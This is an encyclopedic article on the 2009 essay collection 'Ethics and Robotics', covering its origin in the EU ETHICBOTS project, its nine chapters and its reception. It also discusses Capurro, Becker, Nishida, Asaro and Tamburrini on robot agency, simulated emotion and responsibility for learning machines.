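# "Ethics and Robotics" (2009), edited by Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg

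## The book, its origin in a European project, and its reception

*Ethics and Robotics* (2009), edited by Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg, is a short collection of essays on the moral questions that arise when people build robots, live with them and send them to war. It has an introduction and nine chapters, and it grew out of ETHICBOTS, a project on the ethics of human interaction with machines that the European Union funded from 2005 to 2008. The book belongs to robot ethics (also called roboethics), the study of moral questions about designing, using and living with robots. The editors largely leave aside machine ethics, the attempt to build moral rules or reasoning into the machines themselves.

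Capurro studied philosophy in Argentina and Germany and taught information management and information ethics at Stuttgart Media University from 1986 until 2009. In 1999 he founded the International Center for Information Ethics, a network of about 300 scholars, as he recounts in Weng's interview *Quest for Roboethics* (2017). Nagenborg was at the University of Karlsruhe in those years. In his chapter of *Ethics and Robotics*, Capurro (2009) thanks Nagenborg for their discussions within ETHICBOTS.

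In that chapter Capurro uses two descriptions of a robot. The first is a humanlike artificial device that performs tasks autonomously. It goes back to the Czech writer Karel Čapek, whose 1921 play put the first robots on stage. The philosopher Janina Sombetzki, in *Roboterethik* (2016), credits the word to Čapek's brother Josef and derives it from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. "Autonomously" here means only "without permanent human guidance", which is much less than a person's self-government. The second description comes from a German study of 2001 and fits a factory arm as well as an android. It defines a robot as a machine with sensors, moving parts and a controlling computer that extends the human ability to move. Software complicates both descriptions because a program can also be an agent, in the minimal sense of something that acts and has effects, and Capurro finds it hard to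 draw a clear border between robots and programs whose actions affect the physical world. A moral agent must also choose by moral standards and be able to answer for its choices.

### ETHICBOTS

Roboethics was a very young field when the project began. The engineer Gianmarco Veruggio coined the term, and *Outreach initiative*, a short history of the subject by the robotics institute IRI, dates the field's launch to 2004. The first roboethics congress was held that year in San Remo, Italy, and a roboethics committee was set up within the IEEE, the international association of engineers.

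ETHICBOTS stands for "Emerging Technoethics of Human Interaction with Communication, Bionic and Robotic Systems". According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the EU funded it through the "Science and society" part of its Sixth Framework Programme. The grant was a "coordination action", meant for workshops, training and a shared store of knowledge more than for new laboratory work. CORDIS does not list the amount. The University of Naples Federico II led nine partners: the Fraunhofer Society and Stuttgart Media University in Germany, the School of Robotics in Genoa, the University of Pisa and the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, the French research organisation CNRS, the British universities of Reading and Middlesex, and a theological institute in Lugano. Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science at Naples, coordinated the project. TU Wien DIGHUM's profile *Guglielmo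 Tamburrini* describes it as the first European project on the ethics of robotics.

The partners sorted their subject by how closely a person and a machine join. A person may deal with a software agent, may share a home or workplace with a robot, or may carry a bionic device inside the body. Across all three, the statement of objectives on CORDIS names the same worries:

- the preservation of human identity and integrity
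- the use of precautionary principles, which call for care before the proof of harm is complete
- economic and social discrimination
- the autonomy of artificial systems, and who is accountable for them
- responsibility for "(possibly unintended)" uses in war
- the emotional and cognitive bonds between people and machines

The book deals mainly with the last three. It says little about bionics, which appears in no chapter title, though Capurro raises questions about implants in his chapter. War became more prominent. The project described military use as something that might happen to civilian research, whereas three chapters of the book are about machines that armies want for fighting. The partners also hoped to shift attention from limiting research to encouraging and guiding it. The chapter on preventive arms control, which means limiting or banning a weapon before it is widely deployed,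 does not fit easily with that hope.

In 2008 the project delivered two documents by Weber, Capurro and colleagues, a set of case studies titled *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies* and a set of policy proposals titled *Ethically Motivated Recommendations for EU Policies and Regulations concerning Robotics*. The same ten people signed both, including Capurro, Nagenborg, Tamburrini, Jutta Weber and Edoardo Datteri. Between them, these five edited the book and wrote or co-wrote four of its nine chapters. People outside that group wrote the other five, so the volume is more than the project's proceedings. The ETHICBOTS website has since gone offline.

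### Two journal issues before the book

Some of the book's text is older than 2009. Jutta Weber, Karsten Weber and Daniela Cerqui guest-edited the sixth volume of the *International Review of Information Ethics*, the journal of Capurro's centre, on robots (*Ethics in Robotics*, 2006). The issue is dated December 2006, but Capurro announced its online publication only in May 2007, with apologies, in a message that Menou forwarded to another mailing list (*IRIE 06 on Ethics in Robotics*, 2007). The contents page lists thirteen articles (International Review of Information Ethics, *Ethics in Robotics*, 2006). Two of them, by Peter Asaro and Barbara Becker, have the same titles as their chapters in the book.

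In *On IRIE Vol. 6*, the journal's editors, Capurro, Hausmanninger and colleagues (2006), begin with a spam filter that had wrongly blocked some submissions as sexual material without alerting anyone. They ask who would have been responsible if the contributors had been left out of the issue as a result, and whether the filter was a moral agent. They then set out three levels of reflection: how people live with and use robots, how designers model the relation between user and machine, and why people want robots at all. On the third level, they describe artificial creatures as "a mirror of shared cultural values", a phrase Capurro uses again in his chapter.

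The 2009 volume left out at least two of the journal's papers. Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, defined their field as the ethics "inspiring the design, development and employment of Intelligent Machines", which makes it largely a matter for the engineering profession. In the same issue, John Sullins argued that a robot could be a real moral agent without being a person. According to his abstract, it would have to act with significant independence from its programmers and operators, behave in a way that one can explain only by ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm, and show that it understands its responsibility to some other moral agent.

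The second forerunner is an issue of the journal *AI & Society*. Satinder Gill and Tamburrini edited it after publishing *Workshop of the ETHICBOTS project* (2007), their report on a two-day meeting in Naples in October 2006. The notes to their introduction, *Guest editorial* (2008), link the issue to ETHICBOTS and to the project's first workshop. The notes say the project lasted two years, while other accounts date it from 2005 to 2008. No chapter of the book first appeared in the issue, but the two share contributors and subjects. The contents list at Springer Professional (2008) includes Tamburrini on learning robots, Datteri on bionic systems, Michael Decker on caregiving robots, and Nagenborg, Capurro, Weber and Christoph Pingel on European regulation.

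Capurro wrote his chapter for a workshop at the University of Pisa in May 2007, and an Italian version came out that July. So at least three of the nine chapters had been in circulation for about two years when the book appeared.

### The nine chapters

The volume has xi + 123 pages. Akademische Verlagsgesellschaft AKA in Heidelberg and IOS Press in Amsterdam published it, and a Spanish library record for Capurro and Nagenborg's *Ethics and robotics* (2009) lists an ISBN for each publisher. Library catalogues name two editors, but the University of Paderborn's entry for Weber's *Robotic Warfare, Human Rights & the Rhetorics of Ethical Machines* (2009) adds Tamburrini as a third.

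Capurro's contents list for *Ethics and Robotics* (2009) gives the chapters in this order. The descriptions of Asaro's and Becker's chapters are based on their abstracts, and the description of Capurro's chapter is based on its text. The descriptions of the other six are based only on their titles.

1. Peter Asaro, "What Should We Want from a Robot Ethic?", treats robots as socio-technical systems, that is, machines together with the people and institutions that design, own and use them.
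2. Guglielmo Tamburrini, "Robot Ethics: A View from the Philosophy of Science", approaches the field from his own discipline.
3. Barbara Becker, "Social Robots – Emotional Agents", asks whether plans for humanlike conversation partners are plausible and what trouble they might bring.
4. Edoardo Datteri and Tamburrini, "Ethical Reflections on Health Care Robotics", deal with robots in medicine and care.
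5. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney, "Robots in War", take up risk and ethics on the battlefield.
6. Jürgen Altmann, "Preventive Arms Control for Uninhabited Military Vehicles", writes on early limits for military craft with no crew on board.
7. Jutta Weber, "Robotic Warfare, Human Rights & the Rhetorics of Ethical Machines", considers robotic war alongside the language of "ethical machines".
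8. Toyoaki Nishida, "Towards Robots with Good Will", turns to the robots' own dispositions.
9. Rafael Capurro, "Ethics and Robotics", reads robots through mimetic desire, the French theorist René Girard's idea that people learn what to want by imitating what others want.

The three military chapters fill pages 49 to 103, or 55 of the book's 123 pages. Health care takes up 13 pages and Capurro's closing chapter seven. A buyer going by the title might not expect nearly half the book to be about war. The publisher also promises a dialogue between Western and non-Western ethicists, but Nishida, the only contributor from Asia, is the only non-Western participant.

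### The editors' standpoint

The description released with the book, reprinted in Moral Machines' notice *Ethics and Robotics* (2009), states that robots depend on human ethical scrutiny and on the moral and legal responsibility of humans, and will continue to do so "in the foreseeable future." It adds that interactions between people and robots already raise serious questions, which are "theoretically less ambitious, but practically more important" than whether anyone could create truly moral machines. The book therefore takes the point of view of people who interact with robots.

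The two claims here need different support. The first is a forecast about what robots will be able to do. The second is about priorities, and it can hold even if the forecast is wrong. Someone who expects moral machines within a generation can still agree that a patient hurt by a surgical robot today is the more urgent case. Capurro told Weng in 2017 that the forecast rested on research in two European projects, ETHICBOTS and ETICA. But ETICA began only in 2009, so it can hardly have informed a sentence in a book published that year. By 2017 Capurro had also dropped the time limit. He said the idea that robots would some day become ethicists, able to reflect critically on who they are, belonged to science fiction.

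The standpoint rests on a distinction that Capurro (2011) draws in *The Quest for Roboethics*, a survey that began as a talk in Japan in September 2009. The phrase "ethics of robots" can mean thinking ethically about robots or trying to make robots think ethically, just as "the love of a child" can mean love for the child or the love the child feels. Capurro complains that talk of "moral machines" sometimes blurs the two meanings.

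Capurro does not object to giving machines rules. In the interview with Weng, he uses "morality" for a society's customs and rules and "ethics" for critical reflection on them. A robot can run on moral rules, but people formulate, fix and interpret those rules, and people are responsible for the result. He considers machine ethics an oxymoron if it means reflection by machines. He therefore disagrees with working researchers less than the word "oxymoron" suggests. His survey quotes the Machine Ethics Consortium, which wanted to add "an ethical dimension" to machines to restrain what they do, and whose prototypes advised people on ethical decisions. One, Jeremy, followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, and another, W.D., followed the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties. Capurro could accept both as rules with human authors. The third, MedEthEx, fits his account less easily because it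 advised on dilemmas in medical ethics using a principle that its makers had discovered through machine learning. People still chose the framework and the method and could inspect the outcome, but they did not quite formulate the principle themselves.

### Reception

Very little public response to the book survives. It was mentioned on the Moral Machines blog on 1 November 2009, in a post that lists IOS Press as the publisher and Asaro, Lin, Bekey and Abney among the contributors. The rest of the post is the publisher's description, and it received no comments. Searches in English and German found no reviews.

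Later references to the book are favourable but brief. Sombetzki, in her German survey of the field, lists it in a footnote with twelve other works that offer a way into robot ethics, and she separately cites Datteri and Tamburrini's chapter on the use of robots in therapy. She cites Asaro's essay from the 2006 journal rather than the reprint, which shows that people can read a reprinted chapter without coming to the book. In a later overview, published under the name Janina Loh, she singles out a different 2009 book as fundamental, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines*, on how to teach robots right from wrong. In *Roboterethik*, she spends several pages on Wallach and Allen's scheme of degrees of moral agency. Weng, interviewing Capurro eight years on, quotes the sentence about the "foreseeable future" and asks what follows for regulation. These references are not enough to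 measure the book's influence.

Lin, Abney and Bekey, who had contributed to the 2009 collection, soon edited *Robot Ethics* for MIT Press. Lin posted the preface and contents of the 22-chapter volume in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*. Each of the three wrote an opening chapter, and Asaro, another contributor to the 2009 collection, wrote one on legal perspectives. Capurro, Nagenborg, Tamburrini, Datteri, Becker, Altmann, Weber and Nishida have no chapter in it. The preface presents the book as filling a gap, because readers had to piece the discussion together from scattered books, journals and websites, and it does not mention the 2009 collection. One part of the book covers programming ethics into robots, with Allen and Wallach among the contributors. The MIT Press volume did get a review. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Robot Ethics* praises its clear organisation and its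 overview of the main strands of the field.

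## Social robots: Capurro and Becker on what robots say about people

The editors wanted to look at robots from the standpoint of the people who deal with them. In the closing chapter, on pages 117 to 123, Capurro turns this into the question of why people want to live with robots at all. He begins with envy. He calls it trivial to answer that robots are useful, above all in factories and dangerous places.

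### Mimetic desire and envy

Capurro takes the theory of mimetic desire from René Girard's *La Violence et le sacré* (1972). The theory also explains rivalry, because someone who imitates a model comes to want what the model wants.

According to Capurro, people can envy a robot for what it is. This envy is positive while the robot is a model to imitate, but becomes negative when imitation turns into rivalry. Films and novels often show the rival as an android that lacks feelings or moral sense and is therefore worth less than a human. He names Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* as exceptions. Both admiring and hostile pictures of robots affect how people see themselves, and he traces the wish to enhance the body with implants to this influence.

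People can also envy others for having robots. Capurro expects a "future robot divide", which is a question of justice. He imagines entertainment robots for the rich and service robots for the old and the ill. He also wonders whether only an elite will be able to become cyborgs (part human, part machine), or whether the unemployed might have to accept implants to get certain jobs.

The worry about justice does not depend on Girard's theory of desire. Someone who cannot get out of bed may want a care robot whether or not the neighbours have one, and unequal access would be just as unfair. The theory matters more for the envy of robots themselves.

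### Whether a robot's desires are its makers' desires

A rival in Girard's sense has to want something. Capurro writes that people imitate what a robot "is supposed to desire", and that these desires are "paradoxically our own since we are the creators." On this view, a person who envies a robot envies something that copies human wishes.

The people who make a machine do not necessarily decide what it pursues. A factory arm's programmer sets every target, but engineers working on a machine that learns choose the examples and the training method and then have to find out what it has learned. According to their abstract in Capurro's survey, Dante Marino and Tamburrini examined the limits on predicting such machines in the 2006 journal issue on robots. In the same issue, Sullins used the example of guide dogs. A trainer prepares the dog for a human purpose, yet most people praise the dog as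 well as the trainer.

Capurro could reply that a dog has wants before its training begins and a robot has none. That may be true, but it is a different claim, because if a robot wants nothing, people only imagine its desires, and it makes no difference who built it.

### The hidden object, the scapegoat and human dignity

Capurro calls robots "masks of human desire", a phrase that also appears in the title of the Italian version. The metaphor comes from Plato's *Symposium*, in which Alcibiades compares Socrates to a satyr figure with images of gods inside. The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan took such a hidden image, called an *agalma* in Greek, to stand for the object of desire that nobody can reach. Capurro thinks every idea of a robot contains an object of this kind.

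Capurro adds a passage from Plato's *Timaeus*, where a divine craftsman makes the world as an *agalma* of the divine and enjoys it so much that he wants to make the copy more like the original. If roboticists are in the same position, building a humanlike robot will make them want to build a more humanlike one. The metaphor shifts, since robots are masks in one paragraph and the images inside the mask in another. Capurro says we should "unmask" the object before it looks like a fulfilment that would justify treating everything, including people, as a means.

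The idea of the scapegoat also comes from Girard, who argued that a community in conflict makes peace by turning on a victim. Capurro suggests that technological societies use robots as scapegoats for "the humanness of humanity", which finds its highest expression in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Talking about robots lets people talk morally about themselves, but it also draws their attention away from violations of the rights of actual human beings. Capurro presents this as a pitfall for ethicists who write about robots, a group that would include him. He offers no evidence that concern about robots reduces concern about human rights, and plenty of people could hold both.

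Capurro holds that human dignity should limit desire, and he places it "above and beyond our own desire". He does not derive it from Girard or Lacan, so it is a separate commitment in the chapter. In the last sentence he grants that cultures differ in their views of dignity and autonomy. This makes dignity a less certain limit than it first appears, at least where two cultures disagree about the same robot.

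It is hard to say what would show the account of desire to be wrong, because Capurro's list of human passions towards robots runs from indifference through idealisation to rivalry and violence, and hardly any attitude falls outside it. His narrower suggestion that mimetic desire might influence the price of robots can be tested, though he leaves the extent open, asking in brackets "how far?" He cites no experiment on this, but researchers could offer the same robot to two groups, tell one of them that people they admire own it, and compare what each group would pay. If both groups would pay the same, that would count against his suggestion.

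He also limits the claim, writing that the full range of passions might not apply yet because robots "still lack intelligence and unpredictable behaviour". He wrote this in 2007, and it is now dated. Chai and Railton (2026), a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, write that AI development increasingly draws on AI systems' capacity to exercise some degree of agency, which they define as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents.

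Physical robots have improved unevenly. On 12 October 2026, Robohub, the site that published Weng's interview with Capurro, ran an article headlined *Humanoid robots can sprint and box – but the real test is doing the laundry*. No robot system could yet handle the whole laundry process reliably, and even folding was still a challenge. A robot that boxes well but folds badly is in a sense unpredictable, but people may not envy it. If Capurro is right, idealisation and rivalry should grow as the remaining gaps in robots' abilities close.

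### Robots as agents

Capurro is also concerned with terminology. Software agents and people with implants both blur what counts as a robot, and he speaks of the "cyborgization" of society as a whole. He advises against responding with a general definition of agency. Drawing on bioethics, he recommends avoiding abstract debates about whether robots have agency or intentions, and asking whether such debates help anyone decide how robots should develop.

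Capurro complains of "sloppy usage of language" among researchers who say that machines learn, have experiences or make decisions. These words suggest that machines have intentions, which nobody has shown. When engineers use "autonomy" or "emotion" to describe something a machine does, the technical sense can also change what people mean when they apply these words to each other. He sees no need "at the time given" to discuss whether robots are persons, because the pressing questions are about human responsibility.

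Capurro later published something close to a general theory. *Toward a Comparative Theory of Agents* (Capurro, 2012) compares robots with the agents described by Aristotle and Kant. He first presented the paper in January 2009, the year *Ethics and Robotics* appeared.

Capurro's *Living with Online Robots* (2015) applies Aristotle's idea of an automaton, which works by itself but on its owner's orders, to robots connected to the internet. For Aristotle, a living thing moves towards an end that it has in itself. An artefact has no end of its own, because its form stays in the designer's mind. Aristotle also separates *praxis*, action that is part of living well, from *poiesis*, the production of something outside oneself, which is all that tools can do. He counted slaves among the tools, and remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

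For Kant, a moral person is the source of the law he or she follows, and has dignity instead of a price. As Capurro reads him, it would be a contradiction for finite beings to manufacture something that is an end in itself.

Capurro then asks, "What moves a robot?" and answers that it is usually a battery and a program. He describes robots' autonomy as their capacity to do what the programmer wants, including "what the programmer wants them to learn", without a direct connection to the programmer. Autonomy, learning and decision are therefore analogies when applied to robots. They keep only an outline of what people do and leave out the body, history and society. This argument gives his earlier complaint about language a firmer basis.

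The clause about learning does not quite repair the argument from making. Aristotle's account of artefacts requires someone to have the form in mind beforehand, but a programmer can want a robot to learn to walk without having in mind the gait it eventually finds. Capurro has a better argument, which is that an agent's material body shapes its possible needs and desires. That argument would hold even if robots learned things that no engineer intended.

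He prefers to ground ethics in bodily life in a shared world, rather than in Aristotle's hierarchy or Kant's sharp division, and calls this a weaker but perhaps more plausible foundation for respect towards "human and non-human agents". He therefore doesn't conclude, as Kant did, that an artificial moral being is impossible, but he calls the moral autonomy of future machines "purely speculative, at least at this stage". Returning to the scapegoat argument, he thinks it cynical to spend public money on the question while some six billion people lack the moral concern they are owed.

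In *Ethical Issues of Humanoid-Human Interaction*, Capurro (2019) recasts his contrast between following moral rules and reflecting on them as one between a "what" and a "who". He thinks a person may depend on a humanoid only if "a who behind the what" takes responsibility. He would let robots decide only within a set context, under rules the person has agreed to in advance.

### Becker on machines that display emotion

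Capurro says little about how a machine is given a friendly face. Becker describes the procedure in *Social robots* (2006), a journal article with the same title as her chapter. She worked at the University of Paderborn and died in 2009, the year the book was published.

The researchers Becker discusses wanted people to trust machines and talk to them for longer. They sorted emotions into types, matched each type to a facial expression, gesture or posture, and turned the results into rules for designers. One of them, Poggi, compiled lexicons of expression, partly from videos of musicians and conductors. In Poggi's scheme, fear goes with an open mouth, visible teeth, tense lips and wide eyes, and grief with lowered eyelids and a downturned mouth. MAX, a virtual agent at the University of Bielefeld, worked similarly. If someone insulted it, it replied and put on a sad face.

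Becker asks what happens to people who deal with machines that seem to have emotions. She leaves open whether machines will ever actually have emotions, and she spends little time on the fact that MAX feels nothing, since most of the researchers agreed on that.

Becker grants some benefits. Avatars in online chats helped users see who was present and pick up interrupted conversations. In the Aurora project, autistic children copied the movements of simple robots, followed their "gaze", and seemed less afraid of them than of people. She still doubts that this justifies using the robots in therapy. Ordinary attachment does not worry her much, because children have always treated dolls as persons and usually knew that the dolls were artificial. The problem becomes acute when a machine serves as a therapist or "social caretaker", because the feelings it suggests are "a pure fiction".

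The tables are flawed too, because observers tend to see what they want to see and the same expression can mean different things in different people and situations. A machine built from a table shows everyone the same few stereotyped faces, and Becker fears this adds to existing pressures to conform.

Like Capurro, Becker draws on Lacan's work, but on a different part of it. In Lacan's "mirror stage", as Becker describes it, the self forms in the regard of others. A robot with "empty" eyes seems to offer a child this regard but does not give it. Becker connects this with the philosophers Emmanuel Levinas and Bernhard Waldenfels and the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman. The eyes and voice of another person make a claim on me, and in responding to it I accept some responsibility for that person. People do not repeat this experience when they deal with machines, so they may become less sensitive to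 the needs of others. Becker admits that the social consequences are speculative.

Some of Becker's argument depends on the lifeless voices and blank eyes of machines in 2006. Better engineering could remove these, but it would not answer her main objection, because a convincing voice makes the fiction harder to see through. The argument about responsibility assumes that time with robots replaces time with people, but someone who would otherwise talk to nobody loses no practice in responding to others by talking to a robot.

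Becker's alternative is to stop treating robots as humanlike partners. Designers would consider a robot's place in a network of people and things, give it particular tasks, and let it act only to carry them out. She doubts that simulated emotion would then have any point. Capurro later quoted her at length and added a newer danger, that online toys can give third parties information a child reveals. He was more permissive, and wrote that humanoids could be useful in treating autism and assisting teachers.

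### Nishida's "Towards Robots with Good Will"

Toyoaki Nishida, a computer scientist at Kyoto University, builds the kind of system that Becker criticises. In a later article, *Towards Mutual Dependency between Empathy and Technology*, Nishida describes a moral norm that protects the weak from being used solely as a means, then cites his chapter for the point that people may not be fully aware of what follows from their dominance over the weak. That citation is the article's only direct clue to the chapter. The rest of the article is evidence of what Nishida thought a few years later, and the chapter may have argued differently.

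Capurro starts from an earlier paper, *Socializing artifacts as a half mirror of the mind* (Nishida and Nishida 2007), which proposes machines that act on a mixture of their owner's intention and social rules. Such a "half mirror" should reflect its owner's will only in part, because some owners want bad things. For Capurro, by contrast, a robot is a mirror of shared values.

In the later article, Nishida imagines a society in which people deal with one another through software. Each person has a "surrogate" that acts for them, while "public mediators" serve the interests of society as a whole. A public body would build the mediators openly and pay for any damage they cause. Nishida thinks this would largely solve the problems of malicious use and of machines so complex that neither maker nor owner can take full responsibility for them. But people would depend even more on machines, and they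 would have fewer opportunities to think about morals and practise them, because their surrogates would do everything for them.

Becker had a similar fear about lost practice. Nishida's answer is more technology, designed to encourage empathy. His "sharing hypothesis" is that the more people share, the more empathy they feel. They might share knowledge, a way of communicating or a first-person view of a situation. His group built a ring of eight 64-inch screens, about 2.5 metres across, that surrounds a user with the view from a distant place. An operator inside the ring can steer a robot as if from within it. The system records the operator's movements, and the robot learns from them how to behave in similar situations.

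Nishida hopes that such work will lead to "empathic agents", which can create and maintain empathy with people. He acknowledges that machines lack the human body and physiology that help people understand one another in new situations, and that nobody has a good measure of how much empathy a technology produces. He expects empathy between a person and a machine to be weaker than empathy between people, but "much better than nothing". Becker would probably disagree with that last phrase, at least where the machine only displays the feeling.

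### Who is the "we"?

Capurro writes throughout of "our" desire, then asks who "we" are. Engineers develop most robots, and he notes that gender scholars treat the "we" of technology as the claim of a masculine culture. He leaves open whether all people have the same divided relation to robots.

Jutta Weber's *Helpless machines and true loving care givers* (2005), which Capurro lists among his references, supports it to some extent. According to its abstract, roboticists often model the relation between person and robot on that of caregiver and infant, so that the robot can learn from the user. That relation is hard to describe as rivalry. Capurro also quotes a finding of ETICA, the later European project, that writing on robotics favours the male word "android" and rarely uses "gynoid", the female equivalent. The project concluded that designers who consider technology neutral overlook what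 many women expect from robots.

Capurro discusses culture at greater length in *An Intercultural Dialogue on Roboethics* (Nakada and Capurro, 2013), a conversation with the Japanese scholar Makoto Nakada. He says that robots fit more easily into Japanese life because people there do not see them as a threat. In the Western debate, he says, people start from a subject cut off from the world and so picture an autonomous robot as another isolated subject, whereas Japanese thought starts from *Ba*, a shared place or situation. He considers the Western debate irrelevant to most Japanese people and suspects that Japanese writers on robot ethics may just be reproducing Western issues.

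Others report a similar contrast. Nakada (2019), in *Robots seen from the perspectives of Japanese culture, philosophy, ethics and aida*, agrees that the autonomy and responsibility of robots are not "hot" topics in Japan, but rejects the conclusion that ethical discussion there is poor. In the 2006 journal issue, Naho Kitano traced the welcome for robots to animism and to *Rinri*, the Japanese idea of ethics, which is concerned with harmony in the community. The foreword to a symposium volume from the Japanese-German Center Berlin (JDZB) contrasts frequent German resistance to care robots with Japanese ease around them, though its author calls the question naive. Tamura, in *From Interiority to Interaction*, describes robots and language models that take part in rituals and take on kinship roles in Japan, and argues that these effects depend less on a machine's inner life than on the interaction.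 Becker also wanted to look at the place of machines in social networks, but she warned against something close to a robot relative.

Most of this is interpretation of traditions and is little evidence of how many people in either country hold each view. Ease with robots also depends on what they are used for. Cosima Wagner, whom Capurro quotes, notes that Japan has rejected military uses of robot technology. Nishida, a Japanese engineer, does not fit the contrast well, because he worries about responsibility for autonomous machines and cites Kant and John Rawls on the dignity of persons. If Capurro replied that Nishida has imported a Western problem, and said the same of every Japanese author who shares the Western worry, no Japanese author could ever be evidence against his claim.

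## Medical and care robots: who is responsible when a machine acts

A hospital robot that dispenses drugs can serve patients in the order they arrive, as long as there is enough for everyone. When an epidemic or major disaster makes some drugs scarce, the robot may have to weigh one patient's need against another's. Asaro's *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* pairs this case with a robot triage nurse, which has to decide which incoming patients get attention first. Reasonable people disagree about how to share out scarce drugs and care, so whoever programs either robot has to take a side. Asaro considers robot soldiers the most demanding case.

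### Asaro's scale from tool to moral agent

Asaro finds three meanings in the phrase "ethics in robotics": the ethics of the people who design and use robots, the ethical systems inside the robots, and the ethics of how people and robots treat each other. Having a machine dispense drugs during a shortage raises all three. The managers who hand over the dispensing must answer for that decision, the engineers need a rule for the machine to follow, and someone must decide whether a robot should do a nurse's work at all. Asaro wants one framework for all three because the underlying problem in each is how to distribute responsibility among people who work with machines.

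Asaro treats the robot as part of a socio-technical system. If a self-driving car carries a fugitive across a state line, it breaks a law unrelated to its task, and nobody would hold the car responsible. Responsibility lies with the designers, manufacturers and users. Asaro's main aim is to keep robots from doing harm, and their moral status is secondary.

Asaro also rejects the idea that every agent is either moral or amoral. Children fall in between, since they cannot sign contracts and are only partly responsible for what they do. The lowest level of his scale is amoral tools such as guns and cars, which extend what a person does. A robot has *moral significance* when its decisions matter morally, even if it cannot recognise this. For example, the choice of which dying patient gets the last dose of a drug matters morally whether it is made by dice, a principle or a robot. A robot with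 *moral intelligence* contains an ethical system built by people, so it can assign values to outcomes or follow principles. A robot with *dynamic moral intelligence* can also learn new ethical lessons, which Asaro thought possible in a rudimentary form with the technology of the time. Full moral agency might require consciousness, the ability to feel pain or fear death, and reflection on one's own ethics. A full moral agent would have rights to life and liberty, and would face punishment for wrongdoing.

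Some steps on the scale depend on a robot's circumstances, while the later ones depend on what the robot itself can do. For example, a first-come, first-served dispenser becomes morally significant when stock runs low, even though its program has not changed. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the specifications alone whether it has bought a mere tool, which is a good reason to look at the whole system.

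Most of this was already in the journal version, Asaro's *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006). The book adds the case of the last dose and a comparison with a hurricane, which kills people without being a moral agent. Robots are not acts of nature, so their designers and users bear a responsibility that nobody bears for a storm. In 2006 Asaro wrote that leaving a decision to dice or a robot was a matter of "the moral weight of the choice once made" and not of the morality of the decider. The book keeps the point about weight but also considers the decider. Flipping a coin may be the fairest method, or it may be wrong because the person who flipped it never considered what was at stake. The book also drops harm to people's feelings, the item closest to Becker's concerns, from the list of harms that robots should not do.

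In both versions of his paper, Asaro warns against treating robots as moral agents too early, because people could then avoid responsibility for what they do through robots. In the book version, he moved this warning into the abstract.

### What legal liability settles

Asaro recommends starting from legal liability instead of moral theory. He expects legal requirements to be the first thing that compels engineers to build ethical robots, so the law will shape the technical solutions. The law also provides a working account of responsibility that can be used before philosophers agree on the right moral theory or on what moral agency "really is". Courts already make corporations, which are not human beings, pay damages when their products hurt people through poor design, bad manufacture or unintended side effects.

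Asaro's legal approach works well when a robot malfunctions. If the dispenser hands over the wrong drug, the patient can sue the manufacturer or the hospital, and the court needs no theory of moral agency. But suppose the robot works perfectly and the policy is unfair. First come, first served favours people who live near the hospital or own a car, and a patient who comes late by bus may die because of it. The robot has no defect, the manufacturer delivered what the hospital ordered, and the hospital may have broken no law. Judges could strike down a policy that discriminates on grounds the law forbids, but to go further they would need a standard of fairness, which the rules on defective products do not contain. Asaro's point about legal pressure then counts against his approach, since engineers who do only what the law compels will have no reason to change the policy.

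Asaro writes that building an established policy into a robot enforces a particular morality, and that people should be able to challenge the policy and hold both the institution and the robot's maker to account for it. He also notes that policies shield individuals, because staff can say they are only following the rules. A robot adds to this protection. A nurse at a counter can make an exception for a patient and then has to defend it, but if a robot takes the nurse's place, there may be nobody in the room who can make one. The law can establish who pays and who has to give reasons, but people still have to argue about the rule itself.

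### What the maker of a learning robot can promise

Asaro holds that the designer of a robot's learning method remains responsible for how effective the method is. Tamburrini approaches robot ethics through a related question, whether the designer can find out how effective the method is. In the abstract, Tamburrini proposes to show what the theory of knowledge and the methods of robotics contribute to ethics. The chapter uses models of how robots learn and interact with their surroundings to analyse autonomy and responsibility.

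An earlier paper, *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006), gives the argument in detail, starting from the user manual. A buyer would like the manual to guarantee that the robot will behave in a certain way under normal conditions. The makers of a robot that learns from experience may be unable to give that guarantee. Marino and Tamburrini use a demanding mathematical theory, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, to explain why.

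In this theory, a learner receives random examples from a fixed distribution *D* and forms a hypothesis *h* about the correct rule *c*. Its error is the probability that the two disagree on a new case from the same distribution:

error(*h*) = P[*h*(*x*) ≠ *c*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*.

A class of rules is PAC-learnable if, for any small ε and δ, a learner with reasonable computing resources can achieve

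P[error(*h*) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

In plain words, the robot will very probably be nearly right. A manufacturer might want to offer that guarantee, but there are several obstacles. Some simple kinds of rule cannot be learned in this sense. Marino and Tamburrini cite a 1988 result by Pitt and Valiant about rules that join two "and" conditions with an "or", such as "over 70 and feverish, or pregnant and bleeding". The result is narrower than their summary suggests, because it applies only to learners that must state their answer in that same form, and it depends on a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute. The theory also assumes that the examples contain no mistakes and that the learner's possible rules include one close to the correct rule. Nobody can check this when the task is to recognise tigers in pictures, because nobody can write down the correct rule for "tiger".

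Even a robot that meets the standard may make disastrous errors. If a dispenser hands out 1,000 doses a day and ε is 0.001, the standard allows about one mistake a day. The formula also counts a mix-up of vitamin pills the same as a fatal overdose.

Engineers often trained a system on some examples, tested it on others, and took a good score as evidence that it would cope with untried cases. But such a system may overfit, following accidental features of its data and doing worse on new cases. Marino and Tamburrini quote a textbook report on five learning tasks with noisy data, where overfitting made one method 10 to 25 per cent less accurate on most problems. A good test score is reliable only if the examples represent the cases to come. They argue that justifying this assumption is as hard as solving the old philosophical problem of induction, which asks how past cases can support conclusions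 about new ones. In *Learning robots interacting with humans*, a later article for the ETHICBOTS issue of *AI & Society*, Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) describe the background assumptions behind robot learning as conjectures and outline research on how to anticipate harmful errors and cope with them.

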